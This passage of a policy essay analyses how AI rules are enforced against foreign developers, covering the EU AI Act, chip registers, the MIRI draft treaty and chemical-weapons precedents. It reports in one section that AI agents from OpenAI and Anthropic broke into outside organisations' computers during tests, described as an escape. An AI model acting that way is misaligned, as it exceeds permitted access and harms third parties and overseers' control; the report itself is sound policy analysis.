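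Prosecutions are the most visible sign of real enforcement, but their number is hard to interpret without some idea of how many violations there were. Few prosecutions may mean that nearly everybody obeys, as with the Dutch licences. Who is charged also matters, because a government that charges only couriers, or acts only on foreign requests, may be doing the minimum. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people with illegally exporting AI servers to mainland China, including one employee of Nvidia and two of Supermicro, as ABC News reported in *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). Taiwan depends heavily on both companies' business, so these charges are more convincing evidence of real enforcement than the arrest of a freight agent would be.

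Budgets are harder to fake for long, although they measure effort rather than results. A ministry that intends to enforce a permit rule needs inspectors who can recognise a server, and it has to keep paying them after the foreign delegation leaves.

The best evidence is an outcome that the local government doesn't measure itself. Air samples provided such evidence for CFC-11. Where no such record exists, researchers can sometimes create one. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and emailed thousands of firms that set up companies for clients, in more than 180 countries, to ask for an untraceable company. International standards require these firms to identify their customers, but nearly half of those that replied did not ask for proper identification. Firms in tax havens followed the standard more often than firms in rich countries such as the United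 States, which had done much to promote it, and neither result could have been found by reading the countries' laws.

Investigators could similarly have buyers ask Malaysian dealers to ship servers to China, and verified chip locations would show how many chips had left Malaysia. On the public evidence, Malaysia is doing more than mock compliance, since the customs seizure was real. But it has not yet enforced its rule against a large operator, and the press reports mention no trial so far.

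### States choose which rules to adopt

Governments tend to adopt rules they were already willing to follow, so good compliance after adoption is weak evidence that adoption caused it. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) suggested that states comply with most treaties because most treaties require little more than the members would have done anyway.

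Beth Simmons found in 2000 that countries that had formally promised the International Monetary Fund not to restrict certain payments were much more likely to leave those payments unrestricted. Jana von Stein re-examined the data in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) and found that most of the apparent effect disappeared after she accounted for how the countries that made the promise had already differed from the others.

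The same problem affects every example of local adoption here. The Netherlands is an American ally, and might have restricted its most advanced machines eventually without being asked. China would have had reasons to favour Huawei whatever Washington did. The Task Force's lists offer a slightly better comparison, because it selected many countries for review when they failed a set number of its standards. But the governments that failed that many also had weaker institutions to begin with.

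The cases do support the narrower conclusion that a rule can change enforcement within the country that adopts it. Malaysian customs officers could not have seized those 72 servers under the Strategic Trade Act as the ministry read it in June 2025, but they did seize them a year later. The cases do not show whether fewer chips now reach China through Malaysia. Some dealers have presumably moved to a neighbouring country without a permit rule, but nobody has published a count that would show this.

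## AI laws that bind foreign developers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 binds developers in California or Hangzhou who supply the European market, even if they have no office in Europe and their own governments have not adopted the same rules. The Act distinguishes models from systems. A general-purpose model is trained software that can do many different tasks, such as OpenAI's GPT models, and a system is a product, such as ChatGPT, that runs on one. A company that develops a model or system and supplies it under its own name is its provider, and a business that uses a system in its work is a deployer.

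### When the Act applies abroad

Under Article 2 of the EU AI Act, a provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose AI model on the EU market must comply with the Act, no matter where the provider is based. The Act also covers foreign providers and deployers of an AI system if its output "is used in the Union", even if nobody in the EU has access to the system.

Suppose a bank in Frankfurt sends loan applications to a contractor in Bangalore, which scores them with an AI system and returns the scores. The contractor has put nothing on the European market, but the EU AI Act still applies to it because the bank uses the output in Germany. Without this rule, a European company could avoid the Act by outsourcing. Read literally, the rule also covers a Brazilian consultant whose client happens to forward an AI-written report to Lisbon. The Act's preamble refers to output *intended* for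 use in the Union, which would exclude the consultant, but the article itself omits that word, so the courts may have to decide which wording to follow.

The output clause covers systems but not models, and its main effect is still to come. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed most duties for high-risk systems, such as those that score loan applicants, to December 2027 or August 2028. It did not change the Act's territorial reach. Until those dates, the contractor mainly has to avoid the practices that the Act bans and follow some transparency rules.

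### A representative in the Union

A provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative there before it places a general-purpose model on the market. EU data-protection and medical-device laws contain similar duties (Friedl, 2025). Under Article 54, the representative checks that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years, and answers questions from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. Article 22 creates a similar duty for high-risk systems, but the Omnibus postponed it along with the other high-risk rules.

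Requiring foreign developers to appoint a representative in the EU prevents the kind of dispute that arose when Ofcom emailed its notices to 4chan, and it puts some documents where European officials can get them. It does little to help collect fines, because the AI Act fines the provider for breaking the model rules. A developer that doesn't intend to comply can also decline to appoint a representative.

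South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also covers conduct abroad that affects Korean users or the Korean market. Foreign companies must appoint a domestic representative only if they have at least 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million) in worldwide revenue, 10 billion won in Korean sales, or a million daily users in Korea. The maximum fine for failing to appoint one is 30 million won, which is 0.003 per cent of revenue for a company at the worldwide revenue threshold. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least a year, so for now compliance depends on foreign companies wanting good relations with Seoul.

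### The Commission's powers

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. All providers must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, and most must document their models. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm, including cyber-attacks and loss of human control (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

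The Commission can request documents under Article 91 and test the model under Article 92. Under Article 93 it can tell the provider to comply, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines under Article 101 can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to providers with turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with a turnover of €20 million could in theory be fined three-quarters of a year's revenue.

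The Omnibus did not change these powers over models, but it gave the AI Office new ones over systems that a company builds on its own model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT:

| | General-purpose models | Systems built on the provider's own model |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Access to the model for testing | Access to the system, and inspections of business premises in the EU |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m | The same for most breaches; 7% or €35m for banned practices |
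| Daily penalties for continued refusal | None | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |

Inspectors may enter only premises in the EU. The AI Office depends on its own tests, the company's answers and informants to learn what happens in a laboratory in San Francisco. It has opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers, although the EU can do little to protect an American engineer whose employer finds out they used it.

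The office is also small. Its evaluation unit has 36 people, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission prefers to start with technical discussions with companies and to use its formal powers only when those discussions are not enough.

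### Enforcement up to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, reports that the requests went to more than 30 recipients and that some concerned safety and others copyright.

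Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after their AI agents broke into outside organisations' computers during tests. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient.

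Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because Article 2 excludes research and testing before a model's release. The exclusion does not apply to "testing in real world conditions", and the agents did reach real systems. But the Act defines such testing as a planned trial outside the laboratory, and an accidental escape does not fit that definition well. The Commission has a stronger case for any model that was already on the European market, because the exclusion no longer applies to it.

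In September 2026 a Commission spokesman said that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December it had announced no such measure, nor any fine, against a developer outside the EU under the Act's model rules.

European authorities have acted against foreign developers under older laws. Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, fined Luka, the American company behind the chatbot Replika, €5 million in 2025. In January 2026 the Commission used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to open an investigation of X over sexualised images made with its chatbot Grok, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

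### An American company with European revenue

Every available penalty works on a company like Google or Microsoft. Suppose such a company has a worldwide turnover of $40 billion, $8 billion of it from the EU. The maximum fine is $1.2 billion, which the Commission can collect from European subsidiaries and bank accounts. That is less than two months of the company's EU sales, so exclusion from the EU market is a much greater threat.

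Exclusion would also hurt the European businesses that rely on the company's models. The Commission could credibly threaten to recall one dangerous model if customers could go back to its predecessor, but a threat to ban everything the company sells would be harder to believe.

Most large American developers have chosen to cooperate. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the model rules (Soares, 2026, *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty (Digital Watch, *EU AI Act begins as tech firms push back*). Refusing is lawful, but Meta must show that it complies in another way, and the Commission has warned companies that have not signed to expect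 more questions.

A signature does not guarantee quick cooperation. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* reports that the EU spent months seeking access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, and got it only in June 2026. The Commission could not yet compel access. American law may also obstruct access. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) mentions that Anthropic had to withdraw a Mythos-based model under US export controls. A future control of this kind could bar an American company from giving European officials the access they demand.

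### A Chinese company with users but no assets

In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of a newly popular chatbot, what personal data it collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but people who already had it could still use it, and the website remained accessible.

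DeepSeek was later more cooperative with another Italian regulator. In June 2025 the competition authority opened a case because the chatbot did not warn users clearly enough that its answers could contain invented facts. DeepSeek offered better warnings, and in January 2026 the authority made the offer binding and closed the case without a fine. DeepSeek had also been more cooperative in South Korea, where in February 2025 it suspended new downloads at the data-protection regulator's request, admitted that it had partly neglected Korean law, and appointed a local representative. Downloads resumed in April after it revised its privacy policy.

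In both later cases, DeepSeek could satisfy the regulator cheaply and keep its users. Regulators would have less success with a demand that was expensive to meet. A free chatbot has few European customers whose payments a court could redirect, a fine would probably go unpaid, and China's blocking rules could forbid DeepSeek to cooperate. No Chinese company was on the first list of signatories to the EU code in August 2025.

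Regulators' remaining option is to ask Apple and Google, which have a great deal to lose in Europe, to remove an app that its maker won't change. Berlin's data-protection commissioner tried this in June 2025 by reporting DeepSeek's app to both companies as illegal content. Removal from the app stores stops most new installations, but users can still reach the chatbot through a browser unless internet providers also block the site.

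### A publisher of model weights

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge.

The Act treats these publishers leniently. A provider that releases a model under a free and open licence doesn't need a representative or most of the usual documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate of that number is

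C = 6 · N · D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, or fragment of text, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so C is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, a third of the threshold. The Commission can designate a smaller model if it is capable enough, but otherwise the publisher of a model like this need not name anybody in Europe.

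Recalling a model would achieve little after its weights are published. The publisher can delete its own copy, and the Commission can press hosting sites to delete theirs, but neither can retrieve copies people have already downloaded. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's first Llama model on 4chan, about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers, and Meta never got them back. Regulators therefore have to influence the publisher before release.

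Regulators can also enforce the rules against businesses that use the weights. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, if a model's publisher clearly excludes the EU but another company builds the model into a product for the European market, that company counts as the model's provider. It probably has European customers and assets, so the Commission can enforce the rules against it. But it cannot easily describe training data that it never saw, so a careful company will avoid the model.

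### An anonymous group

The Commission cannot fine a developer it cannot identify, and an anonymous group will not appoint a representative. Regulators already face a similar problem with "nudification" services, which turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. The people behind Clothoff, one of the best known, concealed their identities. In October 2025 the Garante ordered its operator, a company registered in the British Virgin Islands, to stop processing Italians' data.

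Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act itself has banned such services, under an amendment in the Omnibus. The ban also applies to people who use an AI system to make these images. But Article 2 exempts individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes, so national criminal law, not the AI Act, applies to a teenager who makes fake nudes of a classmate.

The authorities have to act against the operators through intermediaries, as Ofcom can with websites that defy it. Cutting off payments can ruin a group that sells subscriptions, but it has no effect on one that gives its model away out of conviction. If such a group releases dangerous weights, the authorities can remove the copies they find and prosecute local people who use the weights to commit crimes, but they have almost no way to deter the group.

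### Washington's objections

The US government objects to European digital regulation as a whole. In a February 2025 memorandum, President Trump threatened tariffs in response to foreign fines, taxes and rules aimed at American technology companies. He argued that such measures violate American sovereignty, raise companies' costs and expose sensitive information to foreign regulators. That December the State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner who championed the Digital Services Act, from entering the United States. The Next Web reports that Trump threatened further tariffs after the EU fined Google €890 million in 2026.

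The EU replies that it has a sovereign right to regulate business on its own territory, and that its rules apply to European and foreign companies alike. The French company Mistral has the same duties under the AI Act as OpenAI. The largest fines will still fall mostly on American companies, because most of the largest companies are American. A pattern of leniency towards Mistral would be discrimination, but the uneven distribution of fines is not discrimination in itself.

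The reply is convincing for a chatbot that OpenAI sells to Europeans, and the United States also sets conditions for foreign goods in its market. It is weaker when the Commission asks how an American company runs tests in an American laboratory. The EU can defend those questions too, because an escaped agent could attack a hospital in Lyon as easily as one in Ohio, and the company wants to sell the finished model in Europe. But the less the questions concern products on sale in the EU, the more the Commission is supervising foreign research rather than a European market.

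American concerns about secrecy also deserve an answer, because someone who stole the details of a leading model could misuse them. An AI Office that demands those details has to be able to protect them.

### One version, two versions or none

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules through companies that find it cheaper to follow one standard everywhere. In 2018 Microsoft extended the main rights in the EU's new data-protection law to its customers worldwide. The AI Act may be having a similar effect. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reports that notices telling users they are dealing with AI have already spread, and that Anthropic has announced that future Claude models will put an invisible watermark in their text to comply with the Act. Axios doesn't make clear whether Claude users outside Europe will get the watermark.

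Companies have more reason to apply the Act's rules for models worldwide than its rules for products. Training a leading model is very expensive, so few companies would train a second one for Europe, and a risk assessment of the first covers users in the United States as well as Europe. But the Act isn't the only reason companies make such assessments. Several American companies published safety policies before the Act applied, and California now requires large developers to publish them.

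Developers often offer separate regional versions when the difference lies in the product or the data. In 2023 OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT in Italy after an order from the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, and restored it four weeks later with an age check for Italian users. X agreed in 2024 to stop training Grok on Europeans' public posts, but it made no such promise to Americans. Meta's AI assistant handled only text when it launched in the EU in March 2025.

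Other companies have withheld products. Apple delayed its Apple Intelligence features on European iPhones until April 2025, citing EU competition rules. Meta's licences for all of Llama 4, and for the Llama 3.2 models that process images, deny rights to people and companies based in the EU, though Europeans may use products that others build with these models. Meta blamed unpredictable regulation. Such explanations deserve some suspicion, because a company that wants looser rules benefits from blaming them for a delay that may also have had technical or commercial causes.

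## What this means for an international AI safety agreement

The best objection to drawing lessons for an AI safety agreement from sanctions or export controls is that a treaty binds only the states that accept it, whereas neither the United States nor China agreed to the EU's AI Act. A government that has signed a rule can hardly call it foreign, and it has promised not to shelter people who break it. On this view, consent would remove most of the difficulties that the United States has in enforcing its chip controls abroad and that Britain has in enforcing its rules on foreign websites.

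A government's consent to an agreement helps compliance, but the people it consents for may not share its view. Malaysia joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970. Three decades later, a factory near Kuala Lumpur made centrifuge parts for Libya's secret nuclear weapons programme, on an order from the network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. The company said it thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry, and Malaysian police cleared it. Malaysia had no general export-control law for such goods until it passed the Strategic Trade Act in 2010.

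A more recent example is Syria, where the government that took power in December 2024 promised to cooperate with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention. According to the OPCW (2026), its inspectors went to a site near Aleppo in January 2026 to examine 75 undeclared cylinders that might count as chemical weapons, but the cylinders were gone. Officials said that someone had removed them in December, that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them, and that the government was investigating. Whether or not anyone meant to hide the cylinders, the national government's promise had not ensured that they stayed at the site.

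An AI agreement would depend on many more people. Engineers at a laboratory may own shares in it that would lose value if it stopped training larger models. Data-centre operators have customers to keep, and a provincial official may have spent years attracting the data centre. A later government may disagree with the one that signed, as when the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement after three years. Some states would never sign. Under international law, a treaty creates no duties for a state that has not accepted it, so an agreement that tried to stop AI development everywhere would be an extraterritorial rule for non-members.

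### A draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Californian research group that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. Four of its researchers drafted a treaty, article by article, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would stop the development of artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, until developers can build it safely. They expect this might take decades and acknowledge that governments do not yet want such a treaty.

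The draft limits the number of calculations that a developer may use to train a model:

| Calculations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Inspectors must approve the run and may monitor it |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

The ceiling is low, at a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. Training DeepSeek-V3 took more than three times as much computation as the ceiling would allow. Existing models could stay in use, but nobody could train them further with more than 10²³ calculations.

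For a run in the middle band, the developer would have to show inspectors all its training code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site, would each have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list.

The draft would also require any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Members would have 120 days to find these groups and register their location, type and quantity, with serial numbers where available. They would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. The threshold is almost fifty times lower than that of the new American rule on remote access, which starts at roughly 760 H100s. Scher and colleagues chose 16 because that many H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² calculations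 and two years to perform 10²⁴.

Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would initially be the only members of the governing council, and each would have a veto. Challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspicious sites, would need the council's approval, so either country could apparently block an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stronger rule, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a much larger council vote against it within 12 hours. Even so, no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years. The draft compensates by leaving both countries free to check on each other with satellites and other intelligence.

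States that stayed out of the agreement could not buy AI chips from members. If they pursued superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and eventually act to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. Against these states, the agreement would combine export controls with secondary sanctions, and perhaps with sabotage or force.

### What inspectors can check

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds that many of the same measures for checking compliance recur. The most familiar is physical inspection, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates as ready to use now, though it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding audits, which aim to catch an operator who is actively deceiving the inspectors, are not yet feasible.

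Nuclear inspection is a close precedent for counting chips, but not for judging whether a model is dangerous. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. No comparable test can reveal a model's harmful behaviour before it occurs. The MIRI draft therefore limits computation, although its writers would have preferred to limit capabilities.

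Inspectors also need a rule for when to increase scrutiny. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests doing so if computing patterns don't match the declared work, a scheduled report is missing, a training run exceeds the agreed limit, or an outsider makes a credible accusation. A first offence would lead to correction and extra monitoring. Starting gently makes sense if many early breaches are mistakes, but a state racing to build a forbidden model might finish it while the correction is under way.

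According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), governments could test tracking software on export controls first. That would give engineers useful practice, but it would also associate the software with an American effort to keep chips from China. Chinese negotiators may then find it hard to accept the same software as a neutral part of a treaty.

### The talks in late 2026

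Governments have agreed to far less than the MIRI draft. On 25 September 2026, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a US–China "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). President Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, so the dialogue is less ambitious than it sounds. The Chinese government's statement calls it the AI Dialogue, and both governments' statements mention a channel for communicating about AI incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

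The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on minimum safety guardrails and discussed superintelligence without defining it. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said they also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). But EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that, at the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the dispute over chips also continued. None of these accounts mentions a limit on training, a chip register or inspections.

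The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) describes general calls for cooperation and a report by a scientific panel of 40 experts. Two months later, the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) reported that governments and companies still disagreed about the risks, the necessary safeguards and who should set them. New co-chairs were planning a second meeting in November, according to the center's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

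Scher and colleagues propose starting with confidence-building and transparency and adding binding limits later. The dialogue and the incident channel would fit the first stage, but neither government has committed to the rest of the plan.

### Who would resist, and who would notice

The table lists five obligations that a strict agreement might contain. The first four are in the MIRI draft. The fifth would protect model weights, because a thief who copies the weights gets the model without having to train it.

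| Obligation | Who would resist | Local victim or witness | How violations would come to light | Chokepoint | Existing local crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on training runs | AI companies, investors, armed forces | No immediate victim; engineers and data-centre staff | Power and network readings, repeat runs of declared work, an unexpectedly strong model | Large data centres | Lying to a cloud provider or an official |
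| Chip registration | Owners of smuggled chips, cloud companies, armed forces | Sellers, landlords, technicians | Gaps between factory records and the register | Makers of chips, memory and lithography machines | Customs fraud, tax evasion, forged papers |
| Inspections | Armed forces, customers with secrets, local officials | The inspectors | A refusal is obvious; a staged site is not | Supply of new chips | Obstruction, forgery, bribery |
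| Bans on certain research | Researchers, universities, companies | Close colleagues, who may be involved | Informants, interviews, unexplained gains in efficiency | Computing power for large experiments | Usually none |
| Security of model weights | Companies that dislike the cost, developers who publish weights | The company, if a thief takes them; nobody, if it publishes them | Access logs, copies online | Hosting sites, until copies spread | Hacking and theft of trade secrets, but not publication |

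An obligation is easiest to enforce when a breach leaves an object missing or a document false. Customs officers can act on a false invoice for servers whatever their views on superintelligence, just as Singapore's police could treat a lie to Dell as fraud. A developer that openly publishes its own weights deceives nobody, so stopping it requires a new law.

### Why a research ban is harder to enforce than a chip register

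The draft bans some research because limits on computing power would not hold without it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the calculations needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. If a model needs N₀ calculations today, then after t years it needs

N(t) = N₀ / 3ᵗ

A model that takes 10²⁴ calculations to train today would take only 10²² in about 4.2 years. Someone could then train it in a week on sixteen H100s without anybody's approval. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth almost two years of ordinary progress.

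A chip register is much easier to verify than a research ban because a few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, the memory they need and the machines that print their circuits. Inspectors can take the number of chips that left the factories, subtract those on the register and those certified as destroyed, and look for the rest.

Suppose factories have shipped a million H100s to member states. The register lists 930,000, and inspectors have seen the destruction of 40,000, so 30,000 are missing. At the speed the draft assumes, a hidden data centre with all 30,000 could perform 10²⁴ calculations in about nine hours. But the missing chips could also be in 1,875 separate groups of 16, which the draft allows people to keep off the register. Scher and colleagues don't expect many loose chips to remain. Requiring sellers to register every chip would still be safer, and would cost little relative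 to the price of the chips.

Chips smuggled into China would complicate the count, because their owners would have to declare them to a body that the United States helps to run. The agreement would probably need an amnesty for declared chips, even though this would reward smuggling.

Inspectors have no known total of research to compare with what is declared. Two people can work out a better training method on a whiteboard, and the same idea may make a permitted model cheaper to run and a forbidden one cheaper to train. Inspectors also could not infer secret work from a lack of publications, because honest laboratories would stop publishing under a research ban too. That inference worked in 1942, when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and correctly concluded that they were working on a bomb.

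Witnesses are also less likely to report violations. In Acemoglu and Jackson's model, people report violations only if they have obeyed the law themselves. The people who best understand a secret research project are usually part of it, and so have usually broken the rules too.

Local criminal law gives little help when the jurisdiction does not regard breaking an AI rule as wrongful. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. China had guidelines against the experiment but no law making it a specific crime, so a court jailed him for practising medicine illegally, after finding that his group had forged ethics papers. Prosecutors could use that charge because his research needed patients, doctors and a hospital, none of which an AI researcher needs.

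In the United States, a ban that covered publication would also have to comply with the First Amendment, which a treaty cannot override. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case six months later after another publication printed similar information.

Supporters of a research ban have some answers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and that few people can push the most advanced work forward. It also predicts that AI will automate much of this research. Automation could help inspectors by moving the work onto chips they can monitor, but it would leave fewer human witnesses. Scher and colleagues add that inspectors who examine approved training runs might notice unfamiliar methods.

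Thousands or tens of thousands of people may have the relevant skills, which is few enough to interview. Suppose there are 20,000, of whom 1 per cent do forbidden research, and interviews identify 80 per cent of the guilty but wrongly raise suspicion about 5 per cent of the innocent. The interviewers would then suspect 160 guilty people and 990 innocent ones. These suspicions would be harder to resolve than doubts about a missing server, which can be settled by finding it, because a researcher can't easily prove that she hasn't had an idea.

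A research ban may still be worth having. It would stop companies from openly hiring teams and buying equipment for the work, and would probably slow progress a good deal. Negotiators should not assume that it would stop progress entirely, and the chip limits would have to fall over time to make up for the progress that continued.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention as a template

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the best model for turning a treaty into rules for individuals. Article VII requires each member to prohibit people on its territory from doing what the convention prohibits states from doing, and to back this with criminal penalties. These criminal laws must also apply to the member's nationals anywhere in the world, so a chemist can't avoid them by moving to a laxer country, although prosecutors would still need to get him into custody.

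OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) gives the following figures for the 193 members:

| Measure | 2013 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Laws covering all the basic requirements | 107 | 130 |
| Penal law fully covering nationals abroad | 122 | 132 |
| Laws covering only some basic requirements | 35 | 36 |

By March 2026 the number with complete basic laws had risen to 131. Another 26 members had reported no such law at all. These figures come from governments' own reports about their statutes and don't show whether anyone enforces them. About a third of members still lack complete basic laws after almost three decades, even though hardly anybody defends the weapon the treaty bans.

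Members are even slower to implement amendments at home. In 2019, the year after attackers used the nerve agent Novichok in Salisbury, England, members added that family of poisons to the convention's strictest list. The change took effect internationally in June 2020. Five years later, only 82 members had implemented it domestically, as far as the OPCW knew.

An AI agreement would need amendments far more often than the chemical convention does. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could lower a training limit immediately for 30 days in an emergency. In a country that has to pass a law first, the 30 days would end before its courts could enforce the change. Some members of the chemical convention avoid this delay with statutes that refer directly to the treaty's list. The same method would suit AI limits, but parliaments would be letting a foreign body decide what counts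 as a crime. A training run could also become illegal after a company had lawfully begun it, so any such statute would need to give companies a short period to stop.

Even a complete statute can cover less than its text suggests. After Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had made her friend pregnant, she spread toxic chemicals on the friend's car door, letterbox and door handle at least 24 times. The friend suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Local police showed little interest, but postal inspectors caught Bond on camera. Federal prosecutors charged her under the US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention, and she received a six-year sentence.

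In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction. The statute's wording, taken from the convention, covered almost any harmful use of a toxic chemical. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that American states normally handle minor local assaults, and that the Court would not assume Congress meant to take over that role unless Congress said so clearly. Three justices agreed with the result but not the reasoning. One of them, Antonin Scalia, argued that the statute plainly covered Bond's conduct and that this part of it was unconstitutional.

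The ruling did little damage to chemical disarmament, because putting poison on someone's door handle is a crime with or without a treaty. A similarly narrow reading of an AI statute could do more damage to an AI agreement. If a court decided that Congress had not meant the statute to cover a private researcher with 20 chips in a garage, prosecutors might have no other crime to charge.

Scher and colleagues concede that their definition of AI may be too broad, and broad wording caused the problems with the chemical statute. A statute that gave exact numbers of chips and calculations and explicitly covered individuals would be safer. Large commercial data centres should not raise this problem, because Congress has wide power over interstate commerce.

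### Clauses on crime, extradition and evidence

Any agreement should require members to pass criminal laws, because these give local police a reason to act and satisfy dual criminality. This is easy for a state that already has data centres and competent prosecutors, but harder for a small state with neither, which may copy a statute and then not enforce it. Members could make chip deliveries conditional on a working law, although this would punish some states for being poor rather than unwilling.

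Many treaties against terrorism and torture require states to extradite a suspect or prosecute him at home. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to give each other legal assistance but doesn't explicitly require this. In an AI agreement, a duty to extradite or prosecute would matter most in countries such as China that don't extradite their own citizens.

The case of Hissène Habré, the former dictator of Chad, shows that a duty to prosecute or extradite can work, but slowly. He fled to Senegal in 1990. Senegal belonged to the Convention against Torture, but its courts found they had no jurisdiction because parliament had not passed the necessary law. In 2012 the International Court of Justice ordered Senegal to prosecute him without further delay if it did not extradite him, and a special court in Dakar convicted him in 2016. In an AI agreement, the clause would need deadlines,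 because a developer could finish many training runs in 26 years, and outside observers, because a state could hold a lenient trial to protect a favoured company.

Members should also promise not to use blocking laws against requests made under the agreement. The EU's data-protection law already accepts foreign demands that rest on an international agreement, so a treaty could remove that obstacle. China would have to exempt the agreement from Decree 835 and its ban on giving evidence to foreign authorities. Members would then lose a defence against bad requests, such as a demand for a rival's training code disguised as an inspection. The MIRI draft reduces this danger by forbidding inspectors to take data off the site, though they could still remember what they saw.

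### Clauses on timing and authorship

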